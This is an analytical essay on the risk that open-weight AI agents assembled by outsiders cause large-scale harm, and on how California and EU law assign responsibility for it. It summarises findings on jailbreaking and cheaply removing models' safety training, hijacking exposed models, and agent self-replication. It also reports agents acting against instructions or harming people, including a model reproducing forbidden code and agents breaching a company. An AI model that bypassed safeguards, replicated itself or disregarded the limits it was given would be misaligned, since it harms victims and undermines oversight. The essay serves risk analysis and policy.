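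The agents also resisted some attacks, refusing to help forge an email and recognising some attempts at manipulation. One Kimi agent kept stopping mid-answer on topics such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute these interruptions to the provider's service. The company that hosts a model can therefore still interrupt agents that users assemble themselves.

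The study doesn't show how common such failures are and wasn't meant to, because the researchers went looking for them and needed only one example to prove that a weakness existed. Its most reassuring finding is that the agents rarely used the timer to pursue goals over time, even when their owners told them to act autonomously, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Bugs in the timer may explain part of this, but the agents didn't become more independent after the researchers fixed it.

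That seems to conflict with Shambaugh's experience, but MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to schedule its own work and repeatedly refused to answer its questions. In both cases, much of the agent's independence came from the person who set it up. This supports the assembly reading better than the idea that models become independent as soon as somebody connects them to a harness.

### How many people are doing this

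Nobody knows how many people run their own agents. The largest figure in circulation is for Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. But one person can register any number of agents, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that 54 per cent of the activity on the site came from humans posing as bots.

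Counts of tools and models have similar problems. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports a scan for programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The exposed servers were at 8,758 addresses and required no password. The count leaves out secured servers and doesn't distinguish a company's product from a hobbyist's experiment.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama, a program people use to run downloaded models on their own machines, and found it at 152,137 different addresses. This cumulative total has the same drawback as Bitsight's, and a machine that runs a model isn't necessarily running an agent. But at each address somebody had made a model available outside its developer's control, and the total leaves out private installations.

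The number of OpenClaw users will probably keep growing. Version 2.0, which the foundation released on 30 August 2026, is quicker to install and easier to use, but it still doesn't turn the sandbox on by default.

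## What models outsiders can get and whether their agents could cause a catastrophe

Nothing that OpenClaw's users or the Cairn hacker did came close to a catastrophe, so the deliberate-design premise could be false for small harms and still true for very large ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, gives a usable threshold for very large harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Whether outsiders could cause that much harm depends on which models they can get and what those models can do when run in a loop.

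### How far downloadable models lag

The most recent estimate is from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that an agent has to break through. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so outsiders waited about five months for a model with similar results.

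In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since then. The research group Epoch AI gets a similar figure from its own index of hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from August, scored as well as the best hosted models had six or seven months earlier.

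Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and separates public tests from those with secret questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single published index.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
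|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | General ability | About 2–3.5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
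| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | General ability, secret tests | 8–10 |

The sources disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025. Both may be right, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much better model between those dates, and a single release can close most of a gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the overall gap widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026.

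The secret tests deserve more trust, because developers can train their models towards the public ones. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of GLM-5.3's predecessor. It reports that GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 38 points behind on a private test that involves rewriting programs in another language.

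So the claim that the delay is short has good support, and the claim that it is shrinking has much less. But the argument about danger hardly needs the second claim. If METR's time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, and open-weight models are a fixed number of months behind, then

```
open model's horizon / best hosted model's horizon = 10^(-lag in months / 12)
```

With a lag of four months, outsiders would have 46 per cent of the best available time horizon, and with a lag of seven months, 26 per cent. This assumes that the lag in hacking also applies to time horizons, which nobody has shown. If the lag stayed constant, so would these percentages, but outsiders' horizon would be ten times as long in a year's time as it is now. A constant lag would therefore delay outsiders' access to a dangerous capability by a few months but not prevent it.

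### Open-weight models as agents

Until 2026, open-weight models were much better at answering questions than at long tasks. GLM-5.2 still had this weakness. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that it often scouted a network or completed the first stage of a break-in but got no further. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, as substantially more reliable. Kimi K3 kept track of what it had done, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches. It made progress on a harder set of tasks but solved none of them.

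GLM-5.3 went further a few weeks later. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It found alternative routes through the simulated networks, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had seen the same progress in hosted models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

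Irregular also found a reason to discount some of GLM-5.3's scores. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model had memorised much of the code, which contributed to about 80 per cent of the successes that Irregular examined. The memorising could still help an attacker, because real targets run open-source code too. But the model also reproduced code from memory when Irregular had forbidden it to, which is a problem for an operator who needs an agent to obey limits.

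Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They add that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. If they are right, outsiders have been able to download a model that makes a competent agent only since the summer of 2026, so the scarcity of serious attacks before then is weak evidence about what will happen next.

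### What it takes to run one

Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which each hold 141 gigabytes and cost tens of thousands of dollars. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three. It is also better at hacking than Kimi K3, since CAISI ranked it above every other open-weight model in September.

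Most people would rent access to a model. AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a long attack on a cyber range, one that uses 100 million tokens. The attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but a person with $85 could make 71 attempts with it.

People who run models on their own graphics card have to wait longer than people who rent a machine. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best hosted models within a year. That finding predates the current generation of agents and might not hold for tasks that take an agent hundreds of steps. If it does hold, people can run a capability on a rented machine about half a year after it appears on a laboratory's servers, and on their own computer some months after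 that.

### What becomes of the safeguards

An attacker often doesn't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a published jailbreak. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without any malicious framing, it never refused. People who secure software routinely do the same work, so it is hard to tell from the task alone whether the user is an attacker.

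GLM-5.3's safeguards were about as easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their claim that the model lacks meaningful safeguards is more credible because Irregular, which doesn't sell a rival model, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks.

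When a model does refuse a request, removing its refusal training is cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while leaving its general abilities intact. Three years later, AISI still says that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. This is hard because a defender has to anticipate every way an attacker could remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined methods that had looked durable and found that small changes to the tests could defeat them (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024).

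Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. They then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

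However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This matters because the developer controls the training data, but the operator writes the list of tools, which is line 2 of the folder agent. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that is useful to most customers, but most of the knowledge needed to break into a program is also needed to write one.

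### Other people's models

Some attackers neither download a model nor pay to use one, but hijack models that other people have left exposed online. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy server set up to look like an unprotected AI model. The attackers sent the decoy the agent's full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone for approval.

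The attackers had built a harness with about 74 tools and got the model for it through servers that strangers had left open or through stolen keys to paid accounts. This lets them avoid paying for the model and hide who they are. It also gets around account bans, because the provider sees only the victim's account. The ShinyHunters affiliate had already used a hosted Claude model through a stolen key for three weeks.

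During the monitoring period, Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for usable models and trying out stolen keys. The supply of models is also large. The year-long survey of Ollama servers found them at more than 152,000 addresses, though many of those machines probably run small models, because few people have three H200s. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so it gives no evidence of how well the agent works.

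### Tests of the worst case

A developer that releases a model's weights has to consider how dangerous the most malicious person who downloads them could make the model. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe retraining the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning with a web browser for biology, and for hacking they trained it as an agent on contests in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

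The retrained model did worse in both fields than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the "High" level at which the company requires extra safeguards. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights, which was fair for that model. But o3 is from April 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a model from June 2026.

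The government tests of newer models did less to draw out the models' full abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Their results are therefore a lower limit on what a determined outsider could do. OpenAI's method would be better to repeat on each new release.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The first part of the test used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best outcome for an attacker is to run any code they like on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this with none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

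The second part was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models got to step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11. TechInformed explains that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is less than halfway in practice.

Even so, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, but it means that a model anyone can now download has carried out an entire network attack alone. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if somebody gave it a way in.

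The test range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI's new ranges have stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up with Mythos 5 on three of them, but neither model completed the hardest.

### Firefox for a thousand dollars

Kimi K3 scored zero on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Japan's AI safety institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

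The Firefox attacks exploited a delay in how open-source software gets repaired. A fix becomes public in the source code before most users receive the update, and an attacker can use it to work out what the flaw was, a step that used to take an expert. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the experiment as a controlled test and note that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

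That makes the result more worrying than another hundred hacked shops, because one attack could work on a very large number of people. It also undermines the common defence of using AI to find and fix flaws. When a project fixes hundreds of flaws this way, each published fix gives attackers a clue they can use until users install the update.

Biology is the other route to mass harm, but there is less evidence about it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. An agent also can't grow a virus from a command line, so the danger would still depend on a person with a laboratory.

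### Copies that keep themselves going

An agent that could copy itself and pay for its own computers would no longer depend on the resources of the person who started it. AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests four parts of this ability, using 65 tasks in 20 groups: getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 groups.

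Requiring only one success in ten attempts is a generous standard. A model that succeeds in one attempt in fifteen will meet it about half the time, but would complete four such steps in a row only about once in 50,000 tries. An agent that can retry each step separately would do far better. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and setting up copies that would last.

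An earlier Chinese experiment had made self-replication look closer to solved. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that agents running on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The agents didn't have to earn money, open an account or avoid anyone trying to remove them. In December 2025, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two leading models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023, but it considered success in the real world unlikely.

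An agent that uses an open-weight model can skip one of *RepliBench*'s four parts, stealing the weights, because they are free to download. The agent that Symantec caught didn't even need to install a model. A harness and its instructions take up very little space and can work with any model that responds to requests.

Whether such an agent would spread is a question that epidemiologists ask about diseases. Let R be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it:

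```
R = (machines tried before removal) × (chance of a working copy on each)

If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is 1 / (1 - R)
```

Suppose a copy of an agent has a 1 per cent chance of spreading to each machine it tries, and R is the average number of new copies each copy makes. If defenders remove each copy after it has tried 50 machines, R is 0.5 and the outbreak ends after an average of two copies, counting the first. If they are slower and each copy tries 200 machines, R is 2 and the tenth generation will have about a thousand copies. Defenders can therefore stop a capable agent by removing its copies quickly. Nobody has measured R for an AI agent, and *RepliBench* couldn't because it had no defenders.

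### Whether outsiders have enough computing power

The sceptics' best argument is that a catastrophe needs scale as well as skill, and outsiders can buy far less computing power than developers have in their enormous data centres. The Cairn campaign's figures let us check this. Suppose each break-in did $1 million of damage, which is surely too high for most of the shops involved. Damage of $100 billion would then take 100,000 break-ins, or a million attempts at a success rate of one in ten. At $5 each, the attempts would cost $5 million, which a criminal gang could raise.

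But successful attempts took 23 hours on average. If failures took as long, finishing the million attempts in a month would need

```
1,000,000 × 23 hours / 720 hours = about 32,000 agents at once
```

A company that rented out the computers for 32,000 agents would have ample opportunity to notice. There might not be a million sites as badly protected as the ones the hacker chose, and owners would start repairing them after the first few thousand break-ins. The Firefox attack could affect more people, but a thief would have to take $500 from each of the browser's 200 million users to steal $100 billion.

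This is decent evidence that ordinary crime doesn't add up to a catastrophe, even with very cheap agents. It is weaker evidence about damage that spreads by itself. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, ran on its victims' computers and did about $10 billion of damage by the American government's estimate. That is about a tenth of the damage that would count as a catastrophe, and NotPetya used no AI.

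National figures don't much support the sceptics' case either. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This concentration limits who can train a leading model, but outsiders don't have to train one, and 10 per cent of the world's supply is ample for a state to run one.

The real attack that came closest to this scale happened in Taiwan in July 2026. Kang Lee (2026) recounts in *Dark models* that somebody combined two open-source agent frameworks and ran up to eight agents for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The security company that investigated couldn't tell which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital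 ministry confirmed the intrusion and reported no disruption.

This operation involved only eight agents, and its aim was spying rather than sabotage. But the choice of targets shows that attackers are willing to use such agents against energy companies, and the harm may have been limited because the attackers only wanted to spy.

### Whether defenders get there first

Developers restrict access to some of their models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. These restrictions may be why the attackers in the cases Anthropic reported didn't use its strongest models.

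Restricting access to a model keeps its capabilities from outsiders only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good one. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry's index is less alarming. It puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best models, level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case, because it matches Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The defenders' lead therefore lasted about seven months at most.

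Seven months is long enough to find many flaws, but a hospital or a water company may take years to replace old equipment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers both sides of this dispute. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

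Delangue is right that defenders benefit from open weights, and Hugging Face's experience is better evidence than most people in this debate have. But Hugging Face is an AI company with capable engineers, and it detected the attack before OpenAI did. Most of the organisations whose failure would be catastrophic don't have that kind of expertise.

Some sceptics think the restricted models were never so dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, and no disaster followed. The release shows that a capable model behind filters and account bans is tolerable, but it is weaker evidence that the same capability would be tolerable without them.

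Developers' warnings deserve some skepticism. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the best available. OpenAI earns its money from hosted models and loses revenue when customers switch to free ones. Anthropic has the same interest. But the two companies' warnings mostly agree with the findings of AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, on what open-weight models can do and how little their safeguards prevent.

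The argument that developers withhold dangerous models holds only if all of them do so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American laboratories are slowing their releases over security risks, while Chinese ones are tuning open-weight models to be better at the tasks that raise those risks. Z.ai did withhold GLM-5.3's weights, but only for two weeks, while selected security companies tested the model. As with the many operators in the earlier formula, whether outsiders can get a dangerous model depends on the least cautious developer that has one.

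### A result that would settle it

A convincing test would have to include what existing tests leave out. It would use a model anybody can download, with its refusals removed, in a public harness and on a budget that a small group could raise. The agents would start outside the network, with no password and no prepared route. Professional defenders would be on duty and free to shut things down. The target would be a faithful copy of something essential, such as a regional power grid's control system or a group of hospitals.

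Outsiders' agents would have reached catastrophic scale if they could stop that service for days, and do it often enough that a real attacker could count on succeeding before the defenders learnt from the failures. One success in ten would be enough if failures went unnoticed, but not if the first failure led the defenders to close the way in. A second experiment, on an isolated network with defenders removing copies as they found them, could measure R. If R stayed above 1 for weeks, an outsider would no longer need a data centre.

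A real attack could also provide the answer, but only if investigators recovered enough of its records to identify the model and show how much of the work people did themselves. In Taiwan, investigators couldn't identify the model. But if open-weight models kept catching up on undefended ranges and still failed against live defenders, the premise would be wrong about small harms and right, for now, about the largest ones.

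## Who can be held responsible and where control is possible

If only developers can create dangerous agents, a government needs rules for only a few companies. Regulators know who those companies are, and the companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. Regulating only them would still make sense if other people could build agents that break into shops but not agents that black out a region, because the police and the courts already deal with burglary. It would fail if someone outside those companies could build an agent capable of causing a catastrophe, because the rules wouldn't apply to that person.

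### Two Californian laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes close to writing the deliberate-design premise into law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is a lower threshold than OpenAI's. Such incidents include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

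SB 53 covers agents, but its duties fall on the company that trained the model. The Cairn hacker, Cairn's author and the operator of MJ Rathbun would have had no duties under it. The law deals better with the laboratories' own accidents, because a large developer's plan has to cover internal use of its models, but the reporting rules are narrow. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

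AB 316, another California law that took effect in January 2026, applies to far more people. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent wrote the post by itself. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. AB 316 gives victims no new grounds for suing. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous.

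### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to focus on models. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024, they argue that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tries to get the reader to open a malicious link. The email may mention only an urgent project deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show to the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

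Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners are. They also want to change how models are tested. Since people can misuse any model, testers should find out what new things a model lets attackers do and warn defenders. Outsiders should lead this work because developers have a reason not to test thoroughly. A developer that built the best possible hacking agent from its own model might have to admit that it was selling something it couldn't make safe.

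Much of this has held up. GLM-5.2 never refused to build working attacks when the task gave no sign of malice, and AISI's simulated networks are close to the early-warning tests that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that their view that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically is out of date.

The argument is also weaker for agents than for emails. Someone who asks a model for a single email can hide its purpose, but the provider of a hosted agent's model sees much more of the task. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that judging an account from hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request alone. An operator can still hide a lot by splitting the work between several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

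Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right, since filtering dangerous biology out of training data limits what a model learns, which no email scanner can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for this, because they wrote mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. The tendencies behind the Hugging Face breach came from training, and OpenAI is trying to remove them in training.

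A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that many of the shops the Cairn hacker attacked can't employ a security team to defend them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers should bear some of that cost because they profit from AI, but said in 2024 that no legal tool could make developers do so.

The least-cost-avoider principle places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose 100,000 shops would each have to spend $500 a year to keep out agents like the Cairn hacker's, or $50 million in total, while a company that hosts models could look for such agents for $5 million. With these invented figures, the hosting company would stop more attacks per dollar as long as it stopped more than a tenth as many as the shops would. But it wouldn't stop attacks by someone running a downloaded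 model on their own machines, and the shops' spending would also protect them from human hackers.

### Who is who under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to more kinds of people than SB 53 does, and the duties depend on what each person has done:

| Party | Who this is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops a broadly capable model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The most capable models also require safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
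| Provider of an AI system | Whoever develops a system, such as an agent, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name | Depend on the system's purpose and whether it deals with people |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for purely personal purposes | Labelling of deepfakes and some published text, and further duties for high-risk uses |
| Modifier of a model | Whoever changes another party's model | Those of a model provider, but only if the change is significant |

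A developer is normally a model provider, and an operator is normally a deployer, though an operator who assembles an agent may also be a system provider. When an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, and their providers have different duties (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

The EU's new enforcement powers apply mostly to model providers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

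Even a developer's own experiments may fall outside the Act, which doesn't cover research and testing before a model or system goes on the market. But the exclusion doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission treats a model as already on the market if a company needs it internally to provide a product. Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not intend its tests to involve real companies and one of the two models involved was an unreleased research model.

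### One third of the original training

The Act doesn't define how much someone has to change a model before they become its provider. The European Commission (2025) dealt with this in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test of significance, the guidelines compare the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original model:

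```
provider of the modified model if  C_modification > C_original / 3
```

Many modifiers won't know how much computation the original model took. If they can't estimate it, and the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, they should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or nearly eleven times what it took to train GPT-3. The Commission accepts that few modifications may be this large now and describes the test as forward-looking.

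The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A person who cheaply removed a very capable model's safety training, as *BadLlama* describes for Llama 2, could greatly increase the risk while using far less computation than the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since computation is only an indication, but its *General FAQ* describes exceeding one third as the exceptional case in which a modifier becomes a provider. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

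### The person who adds a loop

Someone who adds memory, tools and a loop to a model uses no training computation, so C_modification is zero. They therefore don't become a model provider, even if these additions improve the agent as much as a year of model progress would.

They may be a system provider, though. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use. A company that writes its own folder agent would be in the same position. The position of a private individual who writes one is less clear. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from a deployer's duties, but not from a provider's. On a literal reading, a hobbyist who builds an agent for their own email could be a provider, although the guidelines' examples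 are all organisations.

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. When the European Commission proposed it, it estimated that 85 per cent of systems would fall into this group, and the folder agent almost certainly does. An operator who gives the agent an unrestricted command line and deletes the approval check on line 8 makes it much more dangerous without changing its legal category.

Changing line 1 can make more difference. Suppose a company changes the goal to "Sort the CVs in Downloads into Interview and Reject". The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must supply documents and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not for high-risk use.

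These duties won't apply until 2 December 2027. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the system's intended purpose as decisive. If several agents coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, the guidelines treat them as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the CV agent in two.

Nannini and colleagues think that agents whose behaviour changes while they are running, in ways nobody can trace, can't comply with the high-risk rules at all. An OpenClaw agent that edits its own instructions every night would probably be one. Nannini and colleagues also recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the model, as line 8 does.

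The Act regulates autonomy more directly in the model than in the agent. In its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it considers the model a systemic risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk then has to consider how others will use it in agents. EU law therefore relies on developers to address catastrophic risks, much as SB 53 does, while its rules for people who assemble agents mostly cover ordinary harms such as unfair hiring.

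### What the EU has said about agents in 2026

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission describes its thinking on them as "only preliminary" in its FAQ. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents mainly as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). In June, the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the chain from model to user, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

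The transparency guidelines are the most specific so far. An agent that may deal with people has to disclose that it is an AI and name the person it is acting for. A provider that can't predict when its agent will meet a person should design the agent to identify itself whenever such a meeting is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, and they apply only once the Commission formally adopts them in every EU language, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

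Shambaugh would have benefited from the second disclosure. He knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, but he had no way to find out whose agent it was. But the duty to disclose falls on the agent's provider, and it is hard to say who that was. The model companies supplied only models, and OpenClaw's developers supplied a harness with no model in it. The provider was most likely the anonymous operator who combined the two, and that person did not want to be named.

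### Authors of free harnesses

Framework developers who give their work away have the lightest duties of anyone in the chain. The transparency guidelines exempt free and open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. Article 25 also excuses developers of free tools from making written agreements with companies that build those tools into high-risk systems. That exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models, so it would cover Cairn's developer but not DeepSeek.

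A harness could lose the first exemption if regulators decided it was a complete AI system. Cairn and OpenClaw do nothing until someone connects a model, which suggests they are components. But a project that came with a default model, ready to run, would look much more like a system. The Act still would not cover a free system unless it fell under the prohibitions, the transparency rules or the high-risk category.

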